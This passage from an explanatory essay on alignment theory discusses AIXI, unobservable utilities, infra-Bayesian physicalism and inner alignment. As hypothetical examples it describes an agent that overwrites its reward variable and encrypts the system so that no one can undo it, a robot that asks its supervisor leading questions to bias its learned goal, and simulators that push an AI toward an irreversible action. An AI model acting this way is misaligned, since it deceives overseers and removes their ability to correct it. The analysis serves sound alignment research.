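Two open questions in UK AISI's learning theory agenda are whether the training loss and the learning coefficient near the current weights can identify the phases of training, and whether the coefficient can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. Watanabe's theorem describes an ideal Bayesian that considers all possible weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. Kosoy told Petillo that researchers in this field work more closely with experimenters than those in Kosoy's own field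 do, and Kosoy approves of this.

### What is missing for a model of an agent

Nearly all of this evidence concerns prediction, whereas AIXI both predicts and plans. On the panel of 100 switches and 400 lamps, a network could perfectly predict which lamps each setting lights up without helping to find the best setting. Engineers also train networks to act, using rewards, but the theory of this is much less developed than the theory of prediction. UK AISI's agenda notes that the data in reinforcement learning change as the policy improves. Training with rewards also leaves open whether the resulting system pursues its reward.

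Acting also makes Li and Teng's worst case more relevant. Their reassuring result holds when no situation becomes vastly more common than it was in training. An agent that changes its surroundings can bring about situations that were very rare in its training data, and a single bad prediction there may lead it into a trap.

There is also no single hypothesis class that all networks learn. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of training examples, and UK AISI's agenda attributes the choice among them to many design decisions, including the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and how engineers divide text into pieces. Even with the same architecture, one training run may memorise its examples while another finds a general rule. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, whether the network could handle longer sequences depended on whether it was a transformer or an LSTM.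 A theorist who wanted to use "the prior of neural networks" in a proof would have to specify the networks and the training procedure.

The theorems also apply to simplified training. The proofs for random hierarchy models and in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* both cover networks trained one layer at a time, whereas engineers usually train all layers together. In its agenda, UK AISI sees a significant gap between typical training set-ups and their theoretical models. Its open questions include whether the noise from training on small batches is essential or merely convenient, why certain learning-rate schedules work better than others, and why rescaling the signals between layers helps so much. UK AISI calls for a systematic catalogue of such puzzles, with either an explanation of each or good grounds to believe that it doesn't matter.

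Even a perfect predictor might not reveal the prior behind it, because predicting the next symbol requires only the combined forecast of the network's hypotheses, not a list of them. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory* concludes that it is easier to build a strong predictive model than to understand its ontology, the kinds of things it represents the world as containing. Alignment theorists want a hypothesis class they can write down and use in proofs, but a trained network supplies only its weights and predictions.

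## Goals and self-location: what alignment asks beyond good learning

Suppose researchers identified the prior behind neural networks, proved that an agent can learn quickly with it, and found a way around traps. The resulting agent would be very good at increasing a number it receives as input. Alignment theorists also want to know whether an agent can care about things it never sees, how it locates itself in the world, and whether training gave it the goal its designers intended. Even an excellent model of learning may lack the terms needed to state these questions.

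### Values about things the agent never observes

AIXI receives its reward as part of its input, as do the agents in most reinforcement learning theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that an agent may value something it does not observe, such as the number of paperclips in the universe or the number of people with malaria.

The obvious workaround is to translate the goal. If *u*(*x*) is the utility of a state of the world *x*, and *o* is everything the agent observes, the agent can maximise

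*u*′(*o*) = E[*u*(*x*) | *o*],

the expected utility given its observations. Averaged over the prior, *u* and *u*′ give every policy the same value, so a Bayes-optimal agent loses nothing. But a regret bound has to hold in each particular world, and there the two can differ.

Suppose an agent runs a malaria programme and chooses each year between spraying, which prevents 400 cases, and bed nets. In world A, nets prevent 1,000 cases. In world B, the mosquitoes bite outdoors and nets prevent none. The agent considers both worlds equally likely and sees only delivery receipts, which look the same in both. It can also run a free survey that reveals which world it is in.

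| Policy | Cases prevented per year in A | Cases prevented per year in B | *u*′ per year in A | *u*′ per year in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, no survey | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Survey, then the better method | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |

The survey policy prevents as many cases as possible in both worlds, so it has no regret by that measure. Measured by *u*′, it loses 100 a year in world B compared with never looking, while never looking loses 500 a year in world A. No learner can therefore have low regret by *u*′ in both worlds. Because *u*′ averages over both worlds until the agent looks, it makes the survey a trap in world B, although the real problem contains no trap.

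*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises two more objections to the translation. First, efficient learning requires assumptions about the utility function, and an assumption that is natural for *u* may make no sense for *u*′. For example, the number of malaria cases is a simple sum over villages, but the expected number given years of receipts may have no simple form. Second, agents with different sensors have utility functions over different sets of observations, so theorists cannot say what it would mean for two agents to share a goal. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that nobody can state the alignment problem formally without a definition of a shared goal.

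Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function of the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They proved that an optimal policy exists for each such function. This allows many more goals, but a goal about malaria must still be translated into a function of that history.

Their extension also raises the question of how to value the agent's end. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, which could mean that the agent dies or just that the hypothesis doesn't cover what happens next. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. If each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's,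 always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The risky policy would be better if the designer assigned a high enough utility to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for interpreting the missing predictions as death. If they represent ignorance instead, the agent can plan for the worst continuation, as infra-Bayesian agents do.

Small models can express hidden values if they don't assume that the agent sees its reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a regret bound for an agent that can estimate its current reward only by running an experiment, which may itself reduce reward. The learning algorithm may have to change too. *Beyond Optimism* points out that optimistic exploration, the principle behind OFUL and UCRL2, can fail when some rewards are unobservable. For example, an optimistic agent might keep choosing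 nets because they could be excellent. It would see evidence against them only if it ran a survey, but if the survey costs money, running it never looks like the most rewarding action.

An agent that values things it cannot observe directly therefore needs a utility function defined over something other than its observations. Its hypothesis class must then describe malaria cases as well as receipts, and its algorithm must look for evidence even when that evidence brings no reward by itself.

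### The agent's place in the world

AIXI prefers short programs that turn its actions into its observations. Physicists also prefer simple theories, but they measure the simplicity of equations about particles or fields. To predict a camera's pixels from such equations, an agent also needs bridge rules, which specify where the camera is in the universe and how the physical state around it becomes an image. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel say that these rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

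In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave Filan an example of what can go wrong. Someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera, and every pixel turns black. The system now considers the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black, and that ordinary physics holds otherwise. If this exception adds 20 bits to the program, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. A physicist would have to describe that particular camera in terms of particles. If this took 1,000 bits, the relative weight would be about 10^−301. Many other strange exceptions are just as short when described in pixels, so Kosoy and Appel expect such an agent to be very unsure what happens after any event that is simple to describe from its own point of view.

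The agent also takes its own existence for granted. The theory of evolution explains how people came to exist. People count this as evidence for the theory, which they also use to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. An agent whose hypotheses begin with its first observation cannot reason this way about its own origin.

The strangest problem comes from an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his scenario, the inhabitants of a simple universe want to influence ours, so they simulate an AI system's experiences and write the results somewhere that is easy to specify in their physics. The AI system then has two explanations for its observations: our universe with long bridge rules, or theirs with short ones. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, it starts with about 10^30 times as much weight. The simulators make correct predictions until they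 choose to make a false one that leads the AI system to do something irreversible. Kosoy admits that this sounds absurd but finds it more convincing the more one thinks about it. If the false prediction is about an action that the system then avoids, the system never gets evidence against it, as with AIXI's dogmatic prior.

Kosoy and Appel argue that long bridge rules can be a much bigger problem for practical learners than for Solomonoff induction, because learning time can grow far faster than the length of the description, as in the password game. For Solomonoff induction, bridge rules of 1,000 bits raise the limit on total prediction error by only about 1,000 bits, though the few remaining errors may be the ones that matter.

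#### Looking for oneself in the universe

Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces the agent's viewpoint with a description of the whole universe, in which the agent has to find itself:

1. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and about the outputs of programs. It might hold, for example, that the number on a calculator's screen equals the output of the program for 7 × 9.
2. A construction called the bridge transform works out which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.
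3. The agent, which knows its own source code, applies this test to itself. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the case in which its code responds to a red room by raising the left arm with the case in which it raises the right. If the physical world differs between the two, the universe runs the agent's code with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

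The towel is no longer special, because a hypothesis that singles out one camera must describe that camera in physical terms. Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would tend to agree about what that universe is like, which would rule out the attack by simulators.

A physicalist agent's goal depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output, so every such agent's utility function has the same domain, and the agent can value a person's welfare without observing the person. But the designer has to accept that a perfect simulation of something is as good as the thing itself. A physicalist paperclip maximiser would be just as satisfied with simulated paperclips. Some people will find that unacceptable, but Kosoy suggests it can also be liberating, because it no longer matters whether our universe is a simulation.

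The main objection has been to the monotonicity principle. In the original theory, an agent could want a program to run but could never want it not to run. For example, it could want more happy lives but not fewer miserable ones. This is because any description of the universe may leave out finer details in which the unwanted program could be running. The agent plans for the worst case, which is always that the program runs, so nothing the agent does makes a difference. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that, with some reasonable extra assumptions, the problem follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, even without physicalism.

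*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version keeps mainly the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows, so an agent can now believe that a program is not running and prefer it that way. However, an agent that starts in complete ignorance of physics and computation ends up confident that the two are unrelated. Learning more can also add possibilities that the transform had excluded, though one would expect it only to remove them.

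A larger gap is that nobody has proved regret bounds for physicalist agents. Kosoy told Filan that simple guarantees should be possible when an agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that loses it almost nothing. Even these guarantees require care, because someone might run the agent's code with false memories. An agent that had to allow for such copies could never trust its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore make the agent responsible for a copy only if the universe actually ran the agent through the past that the copy remembers.

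Self-location places requirements on both the definition of the agent and the hypothesis class, because it changes what hypotheses describe and how a prior measures their length. Linear bandits and tabular MDPs cannot express it, because their standard theorems use no preference for short descriptions and the agent's code is not part of any state. Other small models can, such as those in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which use finite sets of physical histories and computations. In the simplest cases, the only computations are the agent's own responses.

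### Where goals come from

In the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a commenter who likes AIXI raised what may be the most direct objection to using it for alignment. AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so the theory cannot address inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers used to train it.

Wyeth replied that the distinction is less clear than it looks. AIXI receives rewards, but it has to learn what produces them. A malign hypothesis with too much weight could give it a lasting false belief about what produces them, and it might then behave much like a system that had learned the wrong goal.

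For example, a robot earns rewards for putting tools on the red shelf, which is also the lowest shelf. Someone then moves the red shelf to the top. An AIXI-like robot that had guessed the rewards were for using the lowest shelf would stop getting them and would soon try the red one. It would keep using the lowest shelf only if it also believed that trying another would be disastrous. A trained robot that wanted tools on the lowest shelf could know which shelf brings rewards and still not use it. Wyeth accepts that the two cases differ, because AIXI always tries to maximise reward, but suspects that the distinction between goals and beliefs may be fragile.

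#### What AIXI-like agents can get wrong

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, show that agents of this general type can express many other failures. (They have since replaced this report with a later paper.) Their starting point is the designer's true utility, which depends on states of the world. They translate it into a function of the agent's history by the same kind of conditional expectation as *u*′, but using the true environment instead of the agent's prior. Misalignment is the expected gap between this function and the agent's own utility. With both on a standard scale,

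value to the designer ≥ value by the agent's own utility − misalignment.

If an agent achieves 1.5 by its own standard and the misalignment is 0.4, the designer gets at least 1.1. If the misalignment is 3, the guarantee falls to −1.5. Theorists can use this measure to compare designs, but an agent could not use it as its goal because it does not know the true environment.

One hypothetical agent maintains a computer system and discovers that a variable in memory always equals its reward. It sets the variable to an enormous value, then encrypts the system so that nobody can change it back. One remedy is to have the agent simulate possible futures and judge them by its present reward function. Overwriting the variable would then not make a future score any higher. This remedy seems to require an agent with an explicit model of the world, and the agent may still have an incentive to feed its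 own sensors false inputs.

An agent that learns its reward function from people can bias what it learns. Suppose a robot finds paper clips easier to make than pencils, and asks its supervisor a leading question that will almost certainly get the answer "paper clips". If a separate, naive module predicts the supervisor's wishes, the answer might raise its probability that the supervisor wants paper clips from 50% to 90%. If a single Bayesian reasoner handled both planning and learning, the robot would gain nothing by asking, because an answer it could predict with certainty would leave the probability at 50%.

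An agent with no motive to cheat may still learn the wrong goal. If its only evidence is a reward number, a good situation and a faulty sensor can produce the same data. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* models this problem as a generalised MDP whose observed rewards may be false. Standard methods do badly there even under strong simplifying assumptions. Everitt and Hutter recommend richer data that covers situations other than the agent's present one, so that the agent can check a suspicious reward against evidence from elsewhere. Handling corrupted rewards thus depends mainly on the learning algorithm and its data, and small models can already represent the problem.

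#### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Turner argues that rewards shape a trained network's behaviour without becoming what the network aims for. Wyeth thinks this will become less true, because networks are rewarded for success on a very wide range of tasks and for almost nothing else, and because companies want systems that keep learning while they work on long tasks. Such a system could probably tell how well it was doing, and designers could also show it the rewards directly.

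Wyeth describes three ways in which a system might still stop pursuing reward:

- After training, rewards may no longer change the system, so whatever it was pursuing may no longer make sense.
- As the system becomes much more intelligent, it may come to see rewards as just another part of physics and stop caring about them.
- The system may always have preferred a substitute that went along with reward until circumstances changed.

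After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth takes the last two less seriously than before. Neural networks worry people because they generalise well, and Wyeth asks why a change of date that could break a system's goal wouldn't also break its abilities. Wyeth is still unsure whether there is a problem here, but does not recommend acting as though there were none.

The comparison with abilities seems too reassuring. Training will correct a false belief about machines because a system that holds it will fail at repairs, but training provides no correction for a substitute goal that has earned full reward in every training situation. A regret bound would help while rewards continued, since a learner with low regret cannot follow a substitute goal for long where doing so loses much reward. But the bound does not apply once rewards stop, and it allows occasional lapses, one of which could be irreversible.

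Settling the dispute would also require a way to tell what goal a system has. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, so even a robot that keeps driving into walls is optimal for some goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal a utility function, though Kosoy disagrees. A preference for simple goals might exclude such artificial ones, but how simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it.

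Inner alignment therefore depends on both the learning algorithm and the definition of an agent. The algorithm determines which goal training produces, and the definition must let an observer identify that goal. An MDP with a handful of states is enough to illustrate the ambiguity, with two goals that agree throughout training and differ afterwards. But we cannot tell from such a small model which of the two a large network would acquire.
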